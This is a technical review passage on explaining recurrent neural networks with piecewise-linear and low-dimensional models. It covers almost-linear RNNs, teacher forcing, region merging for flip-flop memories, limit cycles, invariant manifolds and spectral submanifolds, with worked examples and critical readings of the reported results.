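A network with 100 units, two of them nonlinear, reproduced the heartbeat in a human electrocardiogram with three regions. Its largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small differences grow, was 1.96 per second, compared with 2.19 for the data. Two regions covered the rising and falling phases, and the dynamics in each were a slowly growing spiral. The third corresponded to the Q wave, a brief downward deflection at the start of the main spike, and its largest eigenvalue magnitude was 1.34.

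Virtual fixed points are worth keeping because they can help explain chaotic activity, as they did in a network trained on one person's brain scans. The network's most visited region had a stable fixed point that lay inside a neighboring region. The state moved towards this point, crossed the boundary before reaching it, and then spiraled away from the neighboring region's own unstable point. The recording had only 360 time steps, so this explanation is less certain than the one for the Lorenz system.

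### Training by resetting the state

Co-training penalizes errors over complete rollouts, which works for sequences of 25 steps in networks that settle. It fails for chaotic systems because training has to compute how a change in the weights affects the state many steps later, and that effect grows over time, as all small differences do in such systems. If differences grow by 10% per step, they are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ times larger after 500 steps, so the gradient explodes and training becomes unstable.

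Teacher forcing limits the growth by resetting the model towards the data during training. In identity teacher forcing, the version that Brenner and colleagues use, the first $N$ units represent the $N$ observed variables. Every $\tau$ steps, the recorded values overwrite those units, and the rest keep their values. With a reset every 20 steps and all variables observed, the growth factor in the example is at most 6.7. If the interval is too short, the model trains only on short predictions, and if it is too long, the gradients explode again. After training, the resets stop and the network generates trajectories on its own.

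The loss therefore describes a network that receives regular corrections, whereas the analyst later studies one that runs freely. In *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026) examined the consequences of this difference, starting with the curvature of the loss. Curvature is how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and statisticians use it to judge how precisely the data determine the parameters.

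During a training run with resets, the network passes through one particular sequence of regions, and the curvature of the loss treats that sequence as certain. Near a boundary, however, noisy data may fit two regions almost equally well. Herz and colleagues built a probabilistic version of the AL-RNN, in which the state and the measurements are noisy and each nonlinear unit turns on with a probability that depends on its value. If a step has two possible explanations, regime 1 with probability $p$ and regime 0 with probability $1-p$, the curvature that accounts for the uncertainty is

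$$I = p\,I_1 + (1-p)\,I_0 - p(1-p)\,(s_1 - s_0)(s_1 - s_0)^\top.$$

Here $I_1$ and $I_0$ are the curvatures if the regime were known, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the directions in which the parameters would move under each regime. The last term lowers the curvature. It is largest when both regimes are equally likely and $s_1$ and $s_0$ differ.

Herz and colleagues illustrated this with a one-dimensional system that multiplies its state by 0.9 in one regime and by 0.6 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 0.15. From a state of 1, the two regimes' predictions are two standard deviations apart, so a single step gives fair evidence about the regime. From a state of 0.1, they are only a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and a step gives almost no evidence. When Herz and colleagues made the switching more random, the average uncertainty about the regime rose and the curvature fell.

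For AL-RNNs trained on Lorenz data, the total curvature of the training loss under teacher forcing was about 10 to 1,000 times the curvature that allowed for uncertain switching. In most parameter directions, however, the training loss was no sharper. Error bars based on it would be roughly 3 to 30 times too narrow if the excess were the same in every direction, but because it is uneven, no single factor would correct them. The curvature of the training loss is therefore an unreliable guide to how well the data determine a particular weight or boundary.

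An apparent remedy, training on the likelihood of the data under the freely running probabilistic model, can make the reconstruction worse. Herz and colleagues tried this on 12 networks already trained with resets, maximizing the likelihood over windows of five different lengths. The likelihood of held-out data improved, but the distribution of visited states moved away from the true one. The largest Lyapunov exponent, which had been nearly correct, became much too small, meaning the networks had lost some or all of their chaos. When Herz and colleagues adjusted only the noise levels, the likelihood also improved and the underlying dynamics did not change.

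A plausible reason is that a noisy model can represent as noise the variation that the original system produces by amplifying small differences, and the likelihood over a short window barely penalizes this. As with the rSLDS, the experiment shows that a model with a better likelihood is not necessarily more accurate. It does not show that likelihood training must fail, because it covers only one chaotic system and likelihoods over limited windows.

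Pals and colleagues obtained better results by including noise in the model from the start. At every step, their training method combines the network's prediction with the data, giving less weight to whichever is noisier. On recordings of electrical brain activity from 64 electrodes, their model was as accurate as a deterministic network trained with a form of teacher forcing, but it used 3 dimensions instead of 16 and 3,920 parameters instead of 17,952. They suggest that simple dynamics with noise describe these data well, without complicated deterministic chaos. The number of dimensions or regions a system seems to need therefore depends partly on whether some of the variation can be modeled as noise.

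### What the nonlinear units do

Increasing $P$, the number of nonlinear units, one unit at a time in a network trained on a task shows how much nonlinearity the task requires and what it is used for. Brenner and Koppe (2025) did this for a range of tasks in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*. They trained with ordinary backpropagation through time, since these networks have a target output and need not reproduce a chaotic signal.

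| Task | No nonlinear units | With nonlinear units | Role of the nonlinear units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | about as good as with 100 | no significant gain | none needed |
| Recognizing digits read pixel by pixel | slightly worse | best at intermediate $P$ | slightly different slow dynamics for each digit |
| Copying 8 symbols after 200 empty steps | above chance, never accurate | one unit often perfect; all nonlinear worst | separating storage from reading in and recall |
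| Adding two marked numbers in a stream | impossible | one unit cuts the error by orders of magnitude | letting only marked numbers through |
| Integrating a stimulus according to a rule | chance | one unit nearly perfect | a separate region for each rule |
| Turning commands into action sequences (SCAN) | 20–30% correct | over 99.9% with 32 units in each of two networks | separating commands by length and grammar |

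The addition task has the clearest explanation. The final output of a linear network is a weighted sum of all its inputs, and the weight on a number cannot depend on whether that number is marked. One ReLU is enough to create this dependence. If the numbers $x$ lie between 0 and 1 and the mark $m$ is 1 or 0, a ReLU with input $x + m - 1$ outputs $x$ for marked numbers and 0 for the others, and a linear unit can add up these outputs. For the sequence 0.4, 0.7, 0.2, 0.5 with marks on the second and fourth numbers, the ReLU outputs 0, 0.7, 0 and 0.5, which add up to 1.2.

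A trained network with two nonlinear units used a similar gate, but its output also drifted slowly throughout the sequence. The state stayed in one region while unmarked numbers arrived and crossed a boundary at each marked one. Each crossing shifted the output onto a parallel path that ended at the correct sum. With tanh units the error was about ten times higher, because tanh has no sharp boundary between letting a number through and blocking it.

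In the copy task, a network with one nonlinear unit used one region to read in and recall the symbols and the other to hold them during the delay. While holding them, the state moved along a complicated path that led to a cycle, and its position on that path encoded the sequence. This is consistent with the determinant argument, because a network with a single ReLU cannot store information in several stable fixed points. The networks that remember a rule with one nonlinear unit must also store it some other way, and Brenner and Koppe found slow linear modes in them.

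Their result for rule-dependent integration supports the earlier interpretation of the context-dependent network, in which two linear systems approximately described the computation. Here two regions are enough to describe it exactly. Brenner and Koppe obtained the same result when they trained a network both to perform a similar task and to reproduce recordings from the auditory cortex of rodents performing that task.

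Sparse nonlinearity helped most when data were scarce. Brenner and Koppe trained single networks on 11 short cognitive tasks at once, of which a linear network could solve only two. With 20 training examples per task, networks with one to eight nonlinear units did best. With 500 examples, fully nonlinear networks did best. The on/off codes suggest that sparse networks did better with little data because they reused regions across tasks. With two or four nonlinear units, tasks that require a response towards the stimulus shared one set of regions, and tasks that require the opposite response shared another. With 64 nonlinear units, each task had its own regions.

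Two features of the training qualify the conclusion that memory is mostly linear. Brenner and Koppe added a penalty that pushes half of the units to keep their own values from step to step, so some slow modes would have been present even if the task didn't need them. In the film review task, a pretrained word representation and a nonlinear feedforward network processed each word before the recurrent network received it. The result therefore shows that adding up sentiment needs no nonlinear recurrence once another network has scored the words.

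The approach also does not always produce a short explanation. The SCAN system uses 32 nonlinear units in the network that reads the command and 32 in the network that produces the actions, which allows about four billion regions in each. For a readable version, Brenner and Koppe used four nonlinear units in the second network and made the first fully nonlinear. This system was also over 99% accurate, and its second network separated commands containing "and" from those containing "after". But the explanation covers only the second network, and the first remains as hard to interpret as any other nonlinear network.

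### A model of another system, or the system itself

An AL-RNN that adds marked numbers performs the task itself, so its regions are its actual mechanism, not a surrogate for another network's. Like the co-trained GRU, it suits someone who is free to choose the network, and its mechanism may differ from that of an ordinarily trained one. Brenner and Koppe argue that the broad roles, such as gating and switching, recur across activation functions. Performance did follow a similar pattern with tanh units, but the tanh networks separated the roles less cleanly.

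An AL-RNN trained on recordings of the Lorenz system or a heart is a surrogate, and so is one trained on the hidden states of an existing GRU. The switching description of the AL-RNN is still exact, and the theorems about symbol strings still hold for it, but we still have to check how closely it follows the system it was trained on, in the same ways as for a fitted rSLDS. Brenner and colleagues could compare fixed points for the Lorenz and Rössler systems because those systems have known equations. For the heart, they could compare only long-run statistics such as the Lyapunov exponent, and they interpreted the regions by matching them to known phases of the heartbeat.

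## Reducing a trained memory network to the fewest linear regions

An almost-linear network has few regions because its designer limits the number of ReLUs before training. Brenner and Koppe train a separate network for each number of ReLUs and compare the results. Tamura and Tanaka argue that the regions of separately trained networks do not correspond to each other, so an analyst cannot trace how a detailed description simplifies into a coarse one. They also argue that training fails more often as the number of ReLUs approaches the smallest that could work. Instead, they train a network with more ReLUs than it needs, merge its regions, and retrain the simplified network. The network's fixed points determine which regions have to stay separate.

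### At least one region per fixed point

Each region has a single candidate fixed point, $h^* = (I - J_c)^{-1} b$, provided that $I - J_c$ is invertible. No region can therefore contain two fixed points, and a network with $Q$ fixed points needs at least $Q$ regions. Since $P$ ReLUs have only $2^P$ on/off patterns, the network also needs

$$P \ge \lceil \log_2 Q \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If a network has $Q$ fixed points and its trajectories visit exactly $Q$ regions, no piecewise-linear description with the same fixed points can have fewer.

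The proof assumes that every fixed point is isolated and lies inside its region, not on a boundary, which excludes line attractors. When $J_c$ has an eigenvalue of 1, a single region can contain a line of fixed points, so a network that adds up a stream of numbers may need only one region. The bound is useful for memories that store discrete values, such as bits.

Because Tamura and Tanaka count only regions that trajectories visit, they also assume that trajectories visit every region that contains a fixed point. Strong inputs can violate this assumption. In the clipped memory, a pulse of −4 takes the state directly from the upper region to the lower one, so the trajectory visits only two regions, although the network has three fixed points.

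### Why the minimum can be higher

Some regions without fixed points are necessary because they direct the flow between the others. For example, the Rössler network of Brenner and colleagues spirals outward around one fixed point, so the bound is one region, but without its second region the state would go to infinity.

The bound on ReLUs can also be too low. For a memory with two stable states it gives one ReLU, but by the determinant argument a single ReLU cannot produce two stable fixed points. The same argument shows that two regions differing in only one ReLU cannot both contain a stable fixed point. The $2^P$ patterns can be grouped into pairs that differ only in the first ReLU, so a network has at most $2^{P-1}$ stable fixed points. *Fixed points of competitive threshold-linear networks* (2018) gives the same limit for a related class of continuous-time networks, in which every unit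 is a ReLU. A two-bit memory, with four stable states, therefore needs at least three ReLUs, and a three-bit memory needs at least four, in each case one more than the logarithm gives.

### Merging regions

Tamura and Tanaka start with a network of 20 units, ten of them ReLUs, which they call the parent. After training it on the memory task, they solve the fixed-point equation for all 1,024 on/off patterns of the ReLUs, with the input at zero. They then run the parent on a long input sequence and draw a graph with a node for each region it visits and an arrow for each transition observed. One two-bit parent visited 85 regions, and one three-bit parent visited 141.

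The search simplifies the network by replacing chosen ReLUs with the identity function, which passes negative values through unchanged. A replaced unit remains part of the state but no longer creates a boundary, so regions that differ only in that unit merge. The search rejects any replacement that would merge two regions with different fixed points. Further replacements could never separate those regions again, so the search can also skip every larger set that includes the rejected one. With ten ReLUs there are at most 1,024 sets to consider, and the search took a median of 0.2 seconds per parent.

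In the clipped memory, for example, the ReLU $p$ turns on when the value $v = 2x + u$ exceeds −1, and $q$ turns on when $v$ exceeds 1. Suppose training had also produced an unnecessary ReLU $s$, which turns on when $v$ exceeds 0.5 and has no effect on the other units.

| Value of $v$ | $p$ | $q$ | $s$ | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −1 | off | off | off | lower memory |
| −1 to 0.5 | on | off | off | unstable middle point |
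| 0.5 to 1 | on | off | on | none |
| above 1 | on | on | on | upper memory |

Replacing $p$ would merge the lower memory's region with the middle point's, so the rule forbids it. Replacing $s$ merges the second and third rows, and replacing $q$ merges the third and fourth. The rule allows either replacement, and each leaves three regions and two ReLUs.

Replacing $s$ does not change the dynamics, because $s$ has no influence. Replacing $q$ destroys the memory, because the clipped state $\phi(p) - \phi(q) - 1$ becomes $\phi(p) - q - 1$, which equals 1 whenever $p$ is on, and every state ends up at the upper memory. To repair this, training would have to make $s$ take over the function of $q$. A merged graph is therefore only a candidate, and retraining is needed to determine whether a network can realize it.

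For the memory tasks, Tamura and Tanaka took each parent's candidates with the fewest regions and, of those, kept the ones with the fewest ReLUs, up to four per parent. This left 52 candidates for the two-bit task and 37 for the three-bit task, with at least one from each of the 30 parents per task.

### Retraining with the parent as teacher

Each simplified network starts with all of its parent's weights. Over the first 200 of 2,000 training steps, the chosen ReLUs gradually turn into identities:

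$$\phi_a(x) = (1-a)\max(0,x) + a\,x,$$

with $a$ rising from 0 to 1. The parent runs alongside with frozen weights, the same starting state and the same inputs. The loss for a $b$-bit memory with $M$ units is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{M-b}{b}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}}$ is the mean squared difference between the two networks' states. Like the regularizer $R_a$ in co-training, it penalizes rollout errors, but here only the simplified network can change. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}}$ penalizes each remaining ReLU unless its value has the same sign as the parent's and a magnitude of at least 1.

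The task tests memory more than the version Smith and colleagues used. Each channel receives a pulse with probability 0.02 per step, or once every 50 steps on average, and sequences last 200 steps. The task loss and the accuracy score exclude a channel on the step of a pulse and for the next three steps, so the network has time to respond.

### Results on the flip-flop tasks

Tamura and Tanaka trained 30 parent networks for each task and, for comparison, trained small networks directly, also with 30 random seeds. The success rates for reduction are averages over all 30 parents.

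| | Two bits, 4 ReLUs | Three bits, 6 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Success with direct training | 48% | 29% |
| Success with reduction and retraining | 92% | 78% |
| Saddles recovered, direct training | 30% | 24% |
| Saddles recovered, parents | 37% | 28% |
| Saddles recovered, retrained networks | 55% | 41% |

A network succeeded if, with zero input, it had exactly one stable fixed point per memory state, each within 0.3 of its target. The criterion does not include the saddles, the number of regions or output accuracy. "Minimal" here therefore means the fewest ReLUs with which a network stored the right states in the experiments. Task error generally stayed above the parent network's.

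Reduction uses two training runs per network, one for the parent and one for its simplified version. At the measured rates, two direct attempts would succeed at least once in 73% of cases for two bits and 50% for three. Reduction is still better, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

Success depends heavily on which ReLUs are replaced. Tamura and Tanaka compared their candidates with other sets of the same size from the same parents. When they retrained both on the task loss alone, their candidates succeeded in 92% of runs for two bits and 97% for three, compared with 45% and 23% for the other sets. These percentages are calculated over individual runs, so parents with more candidates count for more than they do in the table.

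The teacher contributes less to storing the bits. In a separate comparison, limited to parents that already solved the task, retraining reached 88% and 85% without the teacher and 92% and 78% with it. Retraining without the teacher also gave the lowest task error. Most of the improvement over direct training therefore seems to come from the parent's weights and a suitable choice of ReLUs.

Reduction saves time if the analyst does not know the right size in advance. Tamura and Tanaka estimate that it takes about 2 hours of computing to reach a first success on either task, while a direct search starting at the logarithmic bound takes 5.5 hours for two bits and 7.5 hours for three. The direct search starts with two ReLUs for two bits and three for three bits, sizes at which the limit on stable fixed points already rules out success. Starting one ReLU higher would have saved about 1.8 hours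 on each task. If the size is known, the advantage mostly disappears. The reported training times and success rates imply that reduction takes about 520 seconds per success on two bits and 610 on three, compared with 440 and 750 for direct training.

### Counting regions for three bits

The saddle scores compare each network with an idealized reference. If the three bits are independent and each has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1, the outputs at the fixed points form the 27-point grid $\{-1, 0, 1\}^3$. The eight corners are stable and the other 19 points are unstable. Each unstable point has one unstable direction per zero coordinate, so 12 have one, six have two, and the center has three. The bound is therefore 27 regions and five ReLUs, since four ReLUs give only $2^4 = 16$ patterns and five give $2^5 = 32$.

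The successful networks had six ReLUs, the same number as three separate copies of the clipped memory. Each copy uses two ReLUs and three regions and has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1, so the three together have 27 regions and a fixed point at every point of the grid. Six ReLUs are therefore enough for the full grid, and the missing saddles in the retrained networks are a result of training. For two bits, the same construction uses four ReLUs and nine regions, which meets both bounds. It remains open whether a less regular arrangement could fit all 27 points into five ReLUs.

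A retrained three-bit network typically had all eight corners and about eight of the 19 unstable fixed points. The bound of 27 regions applies only to a network with all 27 fixed points, so it does not prove that a retrained network uses as few regions as its own fixed points allow.

Even the number of regions depends on how they are counted. For one three-bit parent, Tamura and Tanaka found 29 regions after merging when they built the graph from four 5,000-step sequences and included every region with a fixed point. A separate 6,000-step run visited only 27. The same ReLUs were replaced in both cases, and the 6,000-step run missed only two brief transitional regions. A claim that a network has reached the minimum therefore depends on how long the analyst observed it and with which inputs.

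Ordinary networks need not follow the grid either. Sussillo and Barak found 16 saddles with one unstable direction in their 1,000-unit network, rather than the grid's 12, and some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. Their list must be incomplete. According to a theorem in *Fixed points of competitive threshold-linear networks*, if each fixed point counts as +1 when it has an even number of unstable directions and −1 when it has an odd number, the total is always +1. The grid satisfies this, since 8 − 12 + 6 − 1 = 1. If no fixed point is degenerate, the rule also holds for continuous-time tanh networks like theirs, because tanh is bounded. Their 26 points give 8 − 16 + 2 = −6, so the search missed at least seven points with an even number of unstable directions. Smith and colleagues complained that numerical searches leave this kind of uncertainty about whether every point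 has been found.

### Chaotic systems

Tamura and Tanaka also tested the procedure on four chaotic systems with more fixed points than the Lorenz system. Three were versions of the Chua circuit, whose state winds around several scrolls in turn. For these systems, success required the right number of fixed points and a set number of regions.

| System | Fixed points | Regions | Direct training | Reduction and retraining |
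|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 5 | 23% | 82% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 7 | 3% | 49% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 9 | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras, 4 wings | 5 | 6 | 0% | 15% |

The smallest networks found for the Dadras system needed one region without a fixed point. The system's results also show that a correct count can be misleading, because the retrained networks placed only 22% of the fixed points near their true positions.

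### Does the reduced network describe its parent?

Retraining changes the reduced network, so it may work differently from its parent, as the co-trained GRU did from the ordinary one. This pair is easier to compare because the parent stays frozen. An analyst could measure the rollout error between their states, the share of time steps on which the remaining ReLUs agree, and how well their fixed points match one to one. Retraining minimizes the state difference and encourages the ReLUs to agree, but Tamura and Tanaka report neither measure for the finished memory networks. They compare both networks' fixed points with the grid but not with each other.

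An exact copy would recover the same share of the grid's saddles as its parent. The retrained networks recovered 55% and 41%, compared with the parents' 37% and 28%, so retraining must have moved saddles or created new ones. This is an improvement for building an orderly memory network, but it makes the retrained networks less accurate as explanations of their parents.

The comparison of training losses suggests that the penalty on signs is one cause. Counting corners as well as saddles, the parents recovered about 65% of the grid for two bits and 49% for three. Networks retrained without the teacher recovered similar shares, 63% and 49%, though not necessarily the same saddles. Networks retrained with only the penalty on signs recovered 83% and 62%, and had the highest task error. That penalty requires each remaining ReLU to have a magnitude of at least 1, which the parent may not satisfy,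 so it could push a network away from its parent's states even when their on/off patterns agree.

Retraining can change the transitions between regions, so the merged graph does not reliably describe the retrained network. An analyst who wants to explain that network has to draw its graph again. In three examples from the Chua systems, the candidate graphs contained loops, but after retraining the same number of regions formed simple chains.

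In the successful cases, the corners are stable, as in ordinary memory networks, whereas co-training produced eight marginally stable points. The success criterion requires stable fixed points, so this stability is little evidence of what retraining would do without that selection.

Applying the method to an existing network would be harder. The parent networks here were already almost linear, with only 1,024 patterns, whereas a network with many ReLUs usually has far too many to check. For a GRU, an analyst would first have to train an almost-linear surrogate, reduce it, and then compare the result with the GRU, including its saddles and response to weak pulses.

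## Oscillation and chaos, and a smooth alternative to linear pieces

A network that stores bits comes to rest at a fixed point between inputs, where a linear regime built at that point describes it, but a network that produces a rhythm keeps moving. In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) studied a 100-unit vanilla network that outputs a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input. For a given input, they found an unstable fixed point with a single pair of growing complex eigenvalues. Nearby states spiral away from that point until they reach a limit cycle, a closed loop that attracts the states around it.

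### What a closed loop requires

Linearization at the fixed point reproduces the spiral but not the loop. A linear system multiplies every displacement by the same matrix, however large the displacement, so a state that starts to spiral outward never stops. Eigenvalues exactly on the unit circle would not help, because every circle around the fixed point would then be a closed path, and a disturbance would move the state to a different circle, where it would stay.

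A two-unit example makes the difference easy to compute. Let $R$ be a rotation by 30 degrees and $r$ the distance of the state from the origin:

$$h_t = (1.2 - 0.2\,r^2)\,R\,h_{t-1}, \qquad r = \lVert h_{t-1} \rVert.$$

The origin is the only fixed point, and close to it the state's distance from the origin grows by 20% at each step. At $r = 1$ the radius stays constant, so the state circles forever. Near that circle, a deviation in the radius shrinks to 0.6 of its size at each step, so the circle is a limit cycle.

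This network has only one fixed point, so a surrogate that reproduces its fixed points can have a fixed point in only one regime. The state spirals outward in that regime, so some other regime, without a fixed point, has to turn it back. One way to add such regimes is to linearize at twelve points spaced evenly around the circle, keeping the constant term $F(c, u^*)$ of the Taylor expansion at each point $c$. The nearest-point rule then chooses among these twelve points and the origin. The table gives the distance from the origin for a trajectory that starts at $(0.1, 0)$.

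| Step | Network | Linearization at the origin | Thirteen regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.290 | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| 12 | 0.697 | 0.892 | 0.895 |
| 18 | 0.968 | 2.66 | 0.995 |
| 24 | 0.998 | 7.95 | 1.000 |

The approximation with thirteen regimes reaches the loop too early but then stays on it. If it starts on the circle between two expansion points, its state is never more than 0.034 from the true state.

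The eigenvalues of one of these regimes are misleading by themselves. The regime built at $(1, 0)$ has eigenvalues of magnitude 0.77 and a fixed point at $(-0.25, 0.93)$, which suggests that the state spirals in and settles there. But that point lies 105 degrees further around the circle, outside the regime's region, and the state leaves the region after one step. Analyzing the loop requires multiplying the twelve Jacobians in the order the state reaches them. The product has eigenvalues 1 and 0.002. The eigenvalue 1 means that a displacement along the loop persists as a shift in timing, and 0.002 means that a displacement across the loop almost vanishes within one turn.

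### Why the JSLDS resists such regimes

Recurrent switching models and ReLU networks can have regimes like these twelve, whose fixed points lie outside their own regions. The JSLDS discourages such regimes because its update takes every expansion point to be a fixed point and its regularizer penalizes any movement there. In the example, each point on the circle moves by 0.52 per step, which would add 27 to the loss at every step with the regularizer weight of 100 that Smith and colleagues used.

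The JSLDS is nonlinear, though, and could keep the state on the circle with a smaller penalty. The expansion network would return a point about 0.3 from the origin that rotates with the state. The drift there is nearly 0.2, so the penalty is between 3 and 4 per step. Co-training could reduce the penalty much further by changing the network. If the growth factor near the origin fell from 1.2 to 1.02, the drift needed would be about 0.02 and the penalty 0.04. Nobody has co-trained this example, but the loss is lower for an oscillator that is almost a pure rotation, much as it was for marginally stable points in the memory task.

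An oscillator would therefore be a suitable test of the JSLDS. Smith and colleagues proposed looking for cases where the JSLDS fails to find the limits of the fixed-point approach, but it did not fail in any of their three experiments. A brief literature search found no later test, though the search was too narrow to rule one out.

As with the memory network, the test would need frozen weights, because co-training could replace the original oscillation with one that is easier to fit. A high error could still come from poor optimization, so the fit needs to be repeated from several starting points before anyone attributes the error to the dynamics.

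### Computing the surfaces between basins

A complete list of fixed points and their eigenvalues is not enough to determine which attractor each state goes to. In the one-unit memory, the boundary between the two basins is the unstable point. In a network with $M$ units, it is usually a surface of dimension $M-1$, the stable manifold of a saddle, which is the set of all states that converge to that saddle. This surface separates the states that go to one attractor from those that go to another. The saddle also has an unstable manifold, the set of states that converge to it when time runs backwards.

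This surface is flat near the saddle but need not remain flat. Take the map

$$x' = 2x + 1.5\max(0,\, y-1), \qquad y' = 0.5\,y,$$

which has a saddle at the origin. For $y$ below 1, the boundary is the line $x = 0$, and states to its left move further left at every step. Above $y = 1$ the boundary consists of the states that the map sends onto that line. The state $(-0.75, 2)$ moves to $(0, 1)$, for example, so the boundary bends to the left. A state at $(-0.5, 2)$ lies to the left of the saddle but to the right of the boundary. It moves to $(0.5, 1)$, then to $(1, 0.5)$, and continues to the right, whereas the linearization at the saddle predicts that it will go left.

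Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, automated this construction for networks with many units. Their algorithm starts from saddles, or saddle cycles, that an earlier algorithm locates, and then proceeds region by region:

1. In the saddle's own region, the eigenvectors with eigenvalues inside the unit circle span the stable manifold, and those with eigenvalues outside it span the unstable one.
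2. The algorithm samples points on this flat piece and moves them into neighboring regions, backwards in time for the stable manifold and forwards for the unstable one.
3. In each new region it fits a flat piece through the points that arrived, or a curved piece if the region's dynamics rotate.
4. It repeats the procedure from the new regions until it finds no more or reaches a set limit.

Running the network backwards is the difficult step, because the inverse depends on the on/off pattern of the previous state, which is unknown. The algorithm guesses a pattern, computes the previous state, and checks the guess by running the network forward once. If the check fails, it tries other patterns by flipping units on or off.

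The procedure also requires every state to have exactly one predecessor. This holds if the Jacobians of neighboring regions have determinants of the same sign, which Eisenmann and colleagues encourage with a penalty during training. Penalizing 1% of the regions, chosen from those that trajectories cross, was enough to make the map almost fully invertible. A network trained without the penalty may not satisfy the condition.

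Outside the saddle's region, the pieces of the boundary are generally not centered on any fixed point. Regions that a list of fixed points would omit can therefore determine where a trajectory ends.

| Modeled system | Units and ReLUs | Attractors | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 2 units, 10 hidden ReLUs | two stable spirals | not reported |
| Choice between two options | 15 units, 6 ReLUs | two stable points | 0.34 and 0.32 |
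| Voltage of a cortical neuron | 25 units, 6 ReLUs | a resting point and a 38-step cycle of spikes | 1.2 from rest, 2.3 from the cycle's lowest point |

The distances give the size of the smallest disturbance that carries the state into another basin, which the eigenvalues at an attractor cannot provide. In the neuron model, the disturbance needed to leave the resting state is about half as large as the one needed to leave the cycle at its lowest point. Both distances are in the coordinates of the 25-unit state, so they don't translate directly into millivolts.

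To check the computed surfaces, Eisenmann and colleagues measured whether states on them approach the saddle more closely than randomly chosen states do. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the surfaces scored 0.97 for the Duffing model, 0.95 for the choice model and 0.76 for the neuron model. They note that this test is unreliable when the state approaches the saddle slowly, as in the neuron model, because small numerical errors grow along the unstable direction in that time.

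### Evidence of chaos

The same surfaces can show that a system is chaotic. If the stable and unstable manifolds of one saddle cross, they cross infinitely often, and a classical theorem guarantees chaotic trajectories. This is useful when the largest Lyapunov exponent, the usual measure of chaos, is ambiguous. In an 80-unit network trained on a human electrocardiogram, the exponent was only 0.0074, and Eisenmann and colleagues considered it difficult to establish chaos from such measurements alone. They found a point where the stable manifold of one saddle meets the unstable manifold of another, to a precision of about $10^{-10}$, and took this as confirmation of chaos.

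A single crossing between two different saddles does not justify that conclusion, because such crossings also occur in systems where every trajectory settles down. The theorem applies if connections also lead back from the second saddle to the first, but even then the chaotic trajectories need not attract nearby ones. Together, the positive exponent and the crossing make chaos likely but do not prove it.

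Chaos also limits the method, because the manifolds can fold into fractal shapes that no finite set of flat and curved pieces can represent. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows with the total number of regions. If the initial search misses a saddle, the method won't find that saddle's boundary. Eisenmann and colleagues think their approach could extend to fitted switching models, but this would be harder because those models jump at the boundaries between regimes.

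### One curved surface instead of many pieces

Marraffa and colleagues use a single smooth nonlinear model with very few variables instead of linear pieces. In a linear system, if a few eigenvalues are much slower than the rest, a state quickly loses its components along the fast directions and then moves within the flat space spanned by the slow eigenvectors. In a nonlinear system, the corresponding surface is generally curved, and trajectories that start on it stay on it. The spectral submanifold is the smoothest such surface tangent to the slow eigenvectors at a fixed point. It exists if the fixed point has no eigenvalue on the boundary between growth and decay and the eigenvalues do not satisfy certain whole-number relations with one another.

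The construction needs the approximate position of one fixed point $h^*$. The analyst computes its eigenvalues, looks for a large gap between slow and fast ones, and keeps the slow eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix $V$. A program called SSMLearn then fits two polynomials to simulated trajectories of the network:

$$h - h^* \approx V\eta + H\,\phi(\eta), \qquad \frac{d\eta}{dt} = W\,\psi(\eta).$$

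Here $\eta$ contains the one or two coordinates of the reduced model, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ list their products up to a chosen order. The first equation describes the surface, whose curvature comes from $H$. The second describes motion on the surface as a rate of change, because the networks run in continuous time.

The surface can extend far beyond the area where linearization is accurate. In the sine-wave network, it is the two-dimensional unstable manifold of the central fixed point, and it includes the limit cycle. Describing the motion on it with polynomials up to sixth order in two coordinates takes at most 56 coefficients, and recovering all 100 units from those coordinates with a third-order surface takes 700 more. By comparison, the Jacobian at a single point has 10,000 entries.

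The two-unit example is already a cubic polynomial, so one polynomial describes the whole loop that took thirteen regimes above. Beyond a radius of about 3.3, however, the cubic term pushes the state further out at every step, which bounded units like tanh would prevent. A fitted polynomial can therefore be trusted only in the region its training trajectories covered.

### The three networks

| Network | Reduced variables | Distance from the fitted surface | Trajectory error |
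|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two options, evidence on (100 units) | 1 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| Same network, evidence off | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sine wave (100 units) | 2 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Remembering an angle (256 units) | 2 | about 0.01 | about 0.1 |

The trajectory error for the sine wave is large, even though the reduced model oscillates at 1.92 cycles per second and the network at 1.91. Phase drift may explain part of the error. The difference of 0.01 cycles per second puts the model 29 degrees ahead after eight seconds, which on a circle is a distance of half the radius. Marraffa and colleagues do not separate phase errors from shape errors, a distinction that would matter to anyone using the model to predict the network's state at a particular time.

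Their account of the choice network differs from the one based on line attractors and selection vectors. While the network receives evidence, they find two stable points, one for each choice, and an unstable point between them. The evidence moves the unstable point, and the choice depends on which side of that point the network's state starts. The one-unit memory works the same way. A constant input of −0.3 moves its unstable point from 0 to 0.31, so a state that starts at 0 goes to the lower memory.

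For some inputs, the network chooses correctly even though the component of the evidence along the reduced coordinate points towards the wrong choice. This does not refute the selection-vector account, because that account predicts the lasting effect of a brief, weak input. Marraffa and colleagues hold the evidence constant throughout the decision, which changes the fixed points.

The description is most complicated when the evidence is weak. As the relevant input rises from −0.015 to 0.020, pairs of fixed points appear or vanish four times, and no polynomial model attached to a single fixed point covers the full range of inputs. The weakest inputs in the training set, ±0.009, fall within this interval.

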